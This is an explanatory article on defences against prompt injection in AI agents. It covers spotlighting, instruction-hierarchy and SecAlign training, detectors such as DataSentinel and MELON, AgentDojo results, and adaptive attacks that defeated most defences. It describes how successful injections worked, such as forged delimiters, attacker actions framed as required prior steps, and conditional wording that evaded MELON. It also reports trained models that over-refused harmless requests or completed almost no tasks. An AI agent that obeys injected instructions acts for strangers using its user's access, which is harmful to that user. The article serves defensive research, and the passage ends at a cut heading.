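# Prompt-level and architectural defences for AI agents that act on outside input

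## How an agent turns text into actions, and how outside text can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, read the results and act again. The tools are ordinary software functions that might, for example, search a mailbox or pay a bill. Companies now sell agents that write code and browse the web for users.

Much of the text such an agent reads comes from strangers, who can include instructions in it. If the model follows those instructions, the agent acts for the stranger, using the user's access to mail, files or money. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. Some defences try to make the model recognise and disregard the stranger's instructions. Others accept that the model may obey them, and limit what the agent can do as a result. These two kinds of defence intervene at different points in the agent's loop of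 reading text and taking actions, so comparing them requires a fairly exact description of that loop.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails on Project X's progress and send the summary to the user's manager.

The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, whoever wrote it. The context opens with a system message containing the developer's general instructions. It also includes descriptions of the available tools and a user message with the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The software converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for fragments of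 text. The model generates new tokens, and the software converts them back into text. That text is either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. For Project X, the first output would probably be a call to the mail search.

So far the model has only produced structured text and has not searched anything. Costa and colleagues stress that the application decides whether to execute the call. If it does, the application runs the search, appends the emails to the context as a tool message, and queries the model again. The model can then write the summary and request a second tool call to mail it to the manager. The application sends the mail, appends a confirmation, and queries the model once more. The model produces a short closing message and the loop ends.

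Sending the summary is a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something in the world or sends data out. Ordinary code can still stop such an action after the model requests it and before the software executes it.

Real tasks run much longer than three steps. According to Bolin, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence in the second tool result therefore stays in the context through the two-hundredth, unless the software condenses the history to save space.

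### Why instructions and data look alike to the model

Each message in the context carries a role label: system, user, assistant or tool. The software joins all the messages into a single string before every query, so the labels don't physically separate them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace the labels to a formatting trick. Around 2020 people typed speaker names into their prompts so that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would answer a question instead of continuing it. ChatGPT replaced the typed names with markers that software inserts. The tool marker came later, first for the results of simple function calls and then for everything an agent fetches from outside.

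Developers train models to give system text more weight than user text, and to treat tool text only as information. The model learns to weigh these role labels, but no mechanism forces it to follow them. The labels also don't reliably show who wrote the text. In Codex, for example, the user role also covers a description of the machine and standing instructions that the software gathers from several sources.

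Web programmers once faced a similar problem and solved it. If a site builds a command in the database language SQL by pasting in a visitor's input, the visitor can add commands of their own, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such slots, but text in the data slot could still take control of the model. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

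David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database engine handles commands differently from values, whereas a language model processes all of its input the same way, by predicting the next token. Training and markers can shift the prediction, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish instructions from data. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Programmers can fix the ordinary kind, but David C doubts that they can ever fully fix this one.

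That argument rests on how the models work and doesn't show how often they go wrong. Ye and colleagues found that models infer the source of a passage more from how it sounds than from its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the Project X case, one of the emails the search returns is from an outsider and contains an instruction to forward private mail to an outside address. The attacker needed only the user's email address and did not have to break into any system.

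The search result, including the rogue email, goes into the context. On the next query, the model may request the call the user wanted, the one the attacker wanted, or both in turn. In each case, the software receives a well-formed request to the same mail tool, and a simple agent executes it with the user's credentials. If the summary also reaches the manager, the user may not notice the attack.

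Willison (2024) complains that people often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, reproduced on the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Someone who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice has jailbroken it. Prompt injection attacks an application, and an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text from elsewhere. The untrusted text might tell an agent to forward an email, which is an ordinary action and is wrong only because of who asked for it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop such an attack, because the request looks harmless.

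The name "prompt injection" goes back to 13 May 2022, when the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, as Willison (2025) acknowledges. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. Willison proposed the same name the next day and made it popular. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no reliable remedy. In these early cases the attacker was usually the person typing. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that the instructions could sit in outside material such as a web page, which made the person typing the victim. When OpenAI launched a browser with a built-in agent in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved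 security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). In July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security*. By August criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model specifies what an attacker can and cannot do, and a claim about a defence holds only under a particular threat model. Costa and colleagues describe the usual one. They trust the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions, but treat them all as public, so no defence may depend on keeping them secret. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot watch the exchange between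 the software and the model.

Even a tool that seems only to read can carry information out. For example, a search of the public web may leave a trace in a website's visitor statistics. Such a search also returns public, untrusted material, whereas a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted material.

Some of these assumptions are less reliable than others. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, rates the model's training data and the documents in an agent's reference database as only partially trusted, because some attacks start there. Most of the work it reviews treats both as safe. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that users sometimes paste in an attacker's text without realising it, which puts the injection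 inside a trusted message. The threat model also assumes that the agent has only one user, whose identity is known.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls. Limiting who can receive the agent's email would catch some of these mistakes, but searching for injected instructions would not catch any.

### The families of defence

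A defender of the Project X agent could intervene before the model reads the emails, during its training, or after it generates an action request. The table lists the common options and the category Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assign to each.

| Defence | In the Project X case | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level defence | Wording or markup in the context tells the model to take no orders from the emails | LLM-level |
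| Model-level defence | Earlier training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in a tool message | LLM-level |
| Detector | A separate model or test scans the emails for injected text | System-level |
| Confirmation | The user approves each outgoing message | User-level |
| Architectural defence | The software lets mail go to the manager and nobody else, whatever the model outputs | System-level |

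Prompt-level defences, model-level defences and detectors are called probabilistic defences because they make a successful attack less likely without ruling it out. An architectural defence is a control outside the model that determines which actions are possible. It does not make the model itself more resistant, so the rogue email can still manipulate the model completely, but the forwarding fails because the software blocks the address. The same rule also blocks a user who wants to write to an outsider, and the attacker could still corrupt the summary that the manager receives.

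User confirmation falls between the two kinds of defence. It happens outside the model, but its reliability depends on the user's judgement. Costa et al. and Beurer-Kellner et al. both warn that tired users approve actions they should not.

Other authors divide the field differently. Wang and colleagues sort defences by whether they intervene at the text, model or execution level. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, distinguishes model-level and prompt-level separation from architectural mechanisms. Detectors are harder to classify. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues group them with isolation mechanisms because both are added to the system around the model, though they concede that detectors are heuristic and cannot guarantee anything. Grouping defences by location helps an engineer decide where to put the code, but grouping them by what they can guarantee puts detectors with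 prompts and training, because an attacker who finds the right wording gets past all of them.

### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email.

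Each user task is paired with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, giving 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629 in the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

Short programs score the results by checking the simulated world afterwards to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

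They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The last two need not add up to 100%, because if the Project X agent gets confused and sends nothing, neither the user nor the attacker achieves their goal.

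An attack success rate also needs a unit, which can be single attempts or tasks on which at least one of several attempts works. The difference is large. If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

In 2024, every model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and in 8% once a detector was in place. These scores are now out of date, but it is still useful when reading newer ones to know that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A low attack success rate can therefore result from incompetence, which AgentDojo can check for by running the attacker's task on its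 own, as if the user had asked for it.

Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings. Wang and colleagues raise the most serious complaint about benchmarks of this type, which is that the user's prompt specifies the whole task in advance, so a defence can score well by shutting out whatever the agent reads along the way. Much real work requires an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, as when a user asks it to follow the steps in a configuration file. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, adds longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail.

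## Defences that rely on a model recognising injected instructions

The easiest defence to add to the Project X agent is a sentence in the system message telling the model not to follow instructions in emails, but on its own this does little. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested such warnings on OpenAI models in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They generated 1,000 documents, each with an injection telling the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did exactly that. A warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It helped more with an older model, text-davinci-003, but many of the attacks still succeeded.

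Adding examples of how to handle an injection worked better, cutting the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5%. Hines and colleagues give this figure little weight because the examples and the test attacks come from the same set of known tricks.

### Marking the untrusted text

They had more confidence in a method they call spotlighting, which alters the untrusted text throughout to remind the model where the text came from. The developer explains the alteration in the system message and tells the model not to obey any text altered this way.

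The simplest version, delimiting, puts a marker before and after each email. It halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But an attacker who learns the markers can write the closing one into an email, so the rest of the email appears to be outside the untrusted block. Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiting.

Datamarking spreads the marker through the whole text, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character, so the injected instruction in the rogue email carries the mark between its words. In document summarisation tasks, this cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 50% to 3.1%. In tasks that involved answering questions about a document, the rate fell to 8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests. An attacker could try to get around it by writing without spaces or learning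 the marker, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting the marker at random points and choosing a new one for every query. If the software picks five characters at random from a set of 30, an attacker has about a one in 24 million chance of guessing the marker.

Encoding rewrites the whole email in base64, a standard code that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read base64 directly. Attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 0% when it wrote summaries and 1.8% when it answered questions, but the model also became much worse at its ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled the encoded text well. A simple letter-substitution cipher would be a poor choice of code, because an attacker could write gibberish that the software would turn into a plain instruction.

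Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They guess that the marks push untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations. Google's version, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. In Google's tests, this seemed to work mainly by breaking the phrases that trigger an injection into unfamiliar tokens, and the researchers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, the marks may give the model little information about who wrote the text.

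Sandwiching leaves the emails unaltered and repeats the user's request after them, so the Project X model would read the request both before and after the emails. The repetition is meant to make it less likely that insistent instructions in an email distract the model from its task.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success rates as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, then broke both defences with adaptive attacks. Other tests on the same benchmark were much less favourable to defences of this kind. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested four fixed attacks against an agent built on GPT-4o. On average, the attacks succeeded in 16.1% of cases without a defence, 13.4% with delimiters and 9.2% with a repeated request. The most effective attack still succeeded in 28.9% of cases with a repeated request,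 down from 51.0% without a defence.

Delimiting is the weakest form of spotlighting, which may explain some of the gap between the two papers. It doesn't explain the gap for sandwiching, which is the same technique in both. The 1% figure is better read as a good result for one combination of model and attack than as a property of the defence. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, repeating the request also helped the agent complete slightly more of its tasks even when it was not under attack.

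### Training the model to rank its sources

A warning in the prompt relies on the model to tell legitimate instructions from injected ones, which it may never have learned to do. Developers can also train the model to make this distinction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes the best-known scheme. It compares existing language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and it ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools.

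The ranking applies only when instructions conflict. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply, because the two instructions are compatible. The model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, or refuse if it cannot proceed without that instruction.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples for both situations. To teach compliance, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to respond as if the request had arrived whole. To teach resistance, they planted an injection in a search result and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the injection. A separate attacking model, which was rewarded in training whenever an injection confused its target, wrote these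 injections.

Wallace and colleagues simplified the handling of text from tools by treating every instruction in it as a conflict. The Project X model should therefore never follow any instruction in an email, whoever sent it. This simplification also rules out the legitimate instructions that much real work depends on, and Wallace and colleagues list it as something to refine.

They applied the training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections in the results of tools other than the browser. Writing the same ranking into the system message worked far less well than training. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests, one of which consists of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Later work has slowly added levels to the ranking. According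 to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses five levels, no earlier published recipe has more than three or four.

A few months before OpenAI's paper, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme with just two levels, a prompt and data. The application supplies them separately, much as Willison had hoped in 2022. A front end deletes anything in the data that could pass for a delimiter, then joins the prompt and data with delimiters made of reserved tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because the text on either side of a deleted string can join to form a new delimiter.

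StruQ keeps an attacker from forging the boundary between prompt and data, but the model still has to learn to follow only the prompt. StruQ left at least half of its training examples unchanged. In others it added a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake answer that made the first task look finished. The correct output was always the answer to the real prompt.

Training cut the success rate of hand-written attacks on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, from as high as 96% to no more than 2%, and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks optimised by a computer succeeded more often. The strongest, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

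### From SecAlign to Meta SecAlign

*SecAlign* (2024) replaced StruQ's single correct output with a pair of responses to each poisoned input, which is written x below. The good response answers the user's request, and the bad one carries out the injected instruction. Training then minimises this quantity:

L = −log σ( β log [π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β log [π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)] )

Here π is the probability that the new model gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. L falls as the new model favours the good response over the bad one more strongly than the original did. The SecAlign paper does not present the method as a complete solution on its own.

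Researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley applied the recipe to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and it made the model nearly useless as an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's user tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards. The attack success rate after training was 0%, an extreme case of the pattern that Debenedetti and colleagues saw in weak models.

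The cause was that SecAlign had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. When the user asked a model with this flaw to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty message.

Meta SecAlign moves about half of the injections to the beginning of the data. The undefended model now also writes the example responses, answering the clean request to produce the good response and the injected instruction alone to produce the bad one. Training on the model's own writing avoids pulling it towards another model's style, which had also caused damage.

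With both changes, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The share of user tasks completed rose to 84.5%, which is unusual for a security measure. In the logs, the original Llama model often got stuck in loops or produced no usable tool call, and the researchers could not establish why their training fixed this. A newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed slightly fewer tasks after training, 87.6% compared with 89.7% before, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

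The training data contained no agent tasks, so the resistance must have carried over from simple question-and-answer examples. The model could still recognise instructions after training. When the researchers asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training.

The method depends on the software labelling trusted and untrusted text correctly. Each agent test placed an injection in only one message, so the results don't show what happens when several emails reinforce each other. On a simpler benchmark, an optimised attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and the researchers say that prompt injection remains unsolved.

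More training data does not always help. Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one over and over.

### Classifiers

If a detector flags one of the Project X emails, the software can stop the agent before its model reads the text.

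Many detectors are small classifiers. Nasr and colleagues describe three of them, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, as versions of BERT, a compact language model from 2018. Their developers trained them further on harmless prompts and known attacks to classify text as safe or unsafe. Google offers a proprietary detector, Model Armor. A developer can also ask a large general-purpose model whether a text contains malicious instructions.

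A detector can fail by flagging clean text (a false positive) or by passing poisoned text (a false negative). An agent may read hundreds of tool results in one task, so if each false alarm ends the task, even a low false positive rate will stop many legitimate tasks.

### Two tests that use a hidden signal

Data Sentinel tests whether an email can hijack a spare model, which can do no harm if hijacked. The defender chooses a random secret key and tells the spare model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, which is the email. If the model repeats the key, the email probably contains no injection. If it outputs something else, the email has hijacked it, and the software treats the email as contaminated.

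The basic version of this test is called known-answer detection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that it flagged up to 10% of clean texts on some tasks and missed up to 21% of optimised attacks. To address this, they made the spare model easier to hijack, so that it would react to injections a more resistant model might ignore.

Liu and colleagues trained the spare model by alternating two steps for a fixed number of rounds. In the first, they searched for injections that mislead the application's main model but still let the spare model repeat the key. In the second, they retrained the spare model so that it would fail to repeat the key when given those injections but still repeat it when given clean text. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key.

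Liu and colleagues tested the resulting detector on seven ordinary tasks with nine kinds of attack. The false positive rate was close to zero throughout, and the false negative rate never exceeded 7%. But the detector works by detecting a change of task, and they found it less effective when the attacker wants the same task done with a different result. An email that gave false figures for Project X, for example, would contain no rival instruction, so nothing in it would stop the spare model from repeating the key.

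Zhu and colleagues developed MELON, which looks for signs of an attack in the agent's behaviour. If an injection has taken over the agent, the agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request, so removing that request should make little difference to the action.

At each step, MELON runs the model twice. The normal run has the full context, while the masked run has only the tool results and a neutral request, such as to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. MELON records the tool calls from the masked run and compares them with those from the normal run. In the Project X case, the masked run would probably try to forward private mail to the outsider. If the normal run tries to do the same, MELON stops the agent. If the normal run sends the summary to the manager, the calls don't match and the task continues, even though the malicious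 email is still in the context.

MELON keeps the masked run's calls from every earlier step, because the normal run may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's. It compares the meaning of calls instead of their exact wording, by converting each call into a list of numbers and measuring how close two lists are. For emails it compares only the recipients, because the model may phrase the message differently each time. It ignores the text that the model writes alongside its calls. When Zhu and colleagues included that text, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

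The title of their paper calls the defence provable, but the proof covers only an extended version that uses many different neutral requests and averages the results. The chance of an error is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where n is the number of requests, μ is the average similarity score for clean or poisoned runs, and θ is the alarm threshold. With 100 requests and a gap of 0.2 between θ and μ, the bound is about 3.4 in 10,000 (the paper prints 1.8). But the formula assumes that the requests fail independently, and an attacker can write one email that makes many of them fail. Using 100 requests would also require 100 extra runs at every step.

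### How the detectors compare

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON and two ordinary detectors on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as the agent. The table gives averages over the same four fixed attacks as before. The classifier is DeBERTa, a variant of BERT. The last row shows MELON combined with sandwiching.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
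| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 38.1% | 21.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o as detector | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| MELON with repeated request | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

The classifier had a false positive rate of 62%, which explains why the agent completed so few tasks even without an attack. GPT-4o had no false positives, but both detectors stop the agent whenever they detect an injection, whether or not the agent would have obeyed it. An agent with a flawless detector of this kind would therefore complete no tasks under attack. The outsider in the Project X case could then block the summary by sending an email that the detector flags.

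MELON avoids much of this by waiting until the agent is about to act. Its false positive rate was 9.3%, and every false alarm occurred when a user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are dangerous and that the alarms were justified. They have a point, but users do want agents to work through to-do lists, and a defence that forbids this makes the agent less useful.

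MELON also checks only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded it and found that 73% achieved their aim through the text of the agent's reply, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

### Why developers use these defences

Anyone who can edit a prompt can add a warning, a marker or a repeated request. Training takes more resources at the outset, but a model trained with Meta SecAlign runs as fast as the original, and developers can blend its weights with the original's to trade some security for usefulness. Detectors can be added around a model that the developer cannot alter. MELON uses the most computation of these, roughly doubling the number of model calls, although its two runs can take place at the same time.

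These defences also don't need a policy set in advance for each task, such as a rule that the Project X agent may write only to the manager. A model can easily get such rules wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested a filter that had the model choose which tools a task would need and then blocked the others. With OpenAI's o3-mini, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 57.7% to 4.1%.

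An earlier defence called Jatmo trains a separate model for each task, and none of these models follows instructions. Chen, Piet and colleagues note in the StruQ paper that Jatmo reduced the attack success rate to below 1%. But every new task needs a new model, so Jatmo would be poorly suited to an assistant whose user might ask for anything.

An imperfect defence still stops some attackers. Nasr and colleagues are among the harshest critics of detectors, but they think detectors are worth having against crude or opportunistic attacks.

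OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini (2024) to follow the instruction hierarchy. Such training is now normal practice among providers, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), and ordinary training data has a similar effect because it contains many conversations in which the assistant does what the system message asks. This makes correct labelling more important, because training leads the model to give an outsider's text more weight if the software puts it under a trusted label.

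Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues compared their model, Meta SecAlign, with several commercial models, which may also have had undisclosed defences outside the model. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. On SEP, a benchmark that hides extra instructions in ordinary text and involves no tools, attacks succeeded in 52.6% of cases against GPT-5, 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro and 4.0% against Meta SecAlign. The commercial models were evidently good at resisting injections in agent tasks but not at separating instructions from data in general.

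OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for robustness to injections in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second figure is the share of single attempts that the model resisted, about one in 35 injections in outside content still works.

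## How these defences fare when the attacker adapts

Most published attack success rates come from fixed collections of attacks that existed before the test began. A real attacker can study why an attempt failed and rewrite it. An adaptive attack is one that has been revised against a particular defence until it works.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences. The papers proposing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

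Researchers spent years defending image classifiers against pictures altered slightly to cause mislabelling, and other researchers kept breaking those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image-classifier defences were a decade ago. Most papers reuse a list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

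### How the attacks work

All the attacks in the study repeat four steps: propose, score, select and update. To attack the Project X agent, for example, an attacker would write several versions of the rogue email and run a copy of the agent on each. The attacker would score each version by how close it came to getting the agent to forward private mail, keep the best ones, and use them to write the next batch.

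Like most security researchers, Nasr and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is far weaker than good encryption.

Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which change to the text would help the attacker most. They work well on images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but text can change only by whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable and tested only one defence with a gradient attack.

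In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model is trained to write injections. In each session, it writes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and revises the text, repeating this for five rounds. It runs 32 sessions for each case, and training adjusts its weights to make texts like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Against Data Sentinel, the detector with a secret key, the first attempts all failed. Midway through training, a few texts partly worked, and the model quickly refined them into one that beat the detector. Against StruQ, the model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed no real weakness, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

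The search attack needs no training. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new versions at a time. Another model grades each version from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a pool of good but dissimilar candidates to build on. The attack can query the defended agent up to 800 times.

### Results on prompt injection

Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on eight of these, using 80 pairs of user task and injection task from AgentDojo. The table covers seven of the eight. The search figures are the share of pairs for which the search found at least one working injection. The fixed attack uses a standard wording supplied with AgentDojo.

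| Defence | Tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Median queries to first success (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
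| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of pairs on the same undefended model. A developer who had run only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

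The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, has no row in the table because it is itself a trained model. The search succeeded against it in 96% of pairs, compared with 100% for the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B it came from. The training raised the number of queries in a typical successful search from 14 to 37.

The successful injections suggest why the defences failed. Many that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could serve the user. Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which does not contradict that claim. Injections that beat the detectors often read like routine office notices, with no obvious attempt to override instructions. A detector strict enough to catch them would flag many more harmless texts, and Protect AI's detector had already cut the share of completed tasks from 74% to 39%.

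Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of pairs without using any information about the defence, because it found by chance injections that triggered the malicious call in the normal run but not in the masked run, which lacks the user's request. When the attacking model also received a description of MELON, it soon produced injections that gave one instruction for summarising tasks and another for everything else, and the success rate rose to 95%.

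Nasr and colleagues attacked the other two prompt injection defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, with reinforcement learning. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tested, usually by imitating a system message. Against Data Sentinel, they tried to make an application do a different task from the one its developer had set, such as classifying spam instead of judging sentiment. The injections redefined the terms of the task and got past the detector every time. The hijacked application then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

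Nasr and colleagues say that prompt-level defences add no robustness to the undefended model. This is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, but less so for GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large across 80 pairs. The search varies a lot from run to run, though, and they expect that a bigger search budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too. They may well be right, but they did not test this.

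The last two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack succeeded in 96% against RPO. These figures come from a different benchmark, which tests for harmful content, so they don't belong in any average for prompt injection.

### People against the same defences

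Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge fixed a user task, an injection task and a model. Contestants entered an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and tried again. Shorter injections earned more points. Contestants beat every challenge without knowing whether a defence was in place.

The contest and the search attack had 29 cases in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted every case. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

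Each defended challenge in the contest also had an undefended version with the same tasks, so the two can be compared directly. Across five defences and six models for each, contestants' success rate per submission was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30 comparisons, lower in 10 and the same in 3. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 28.8% without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Much of that increase probably came from contestants applying what they had learned on one version to the other, or from stronger contestants happening to work on the defended one, rather than from spotlighting itself.

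MELON was the exception, lowering the rate for five of the six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. That result comes from a single pair of tasks, but it suggests that MELON makes attacks considerably harder for people who don't know it is there.

### What a low rate per attempt is worth

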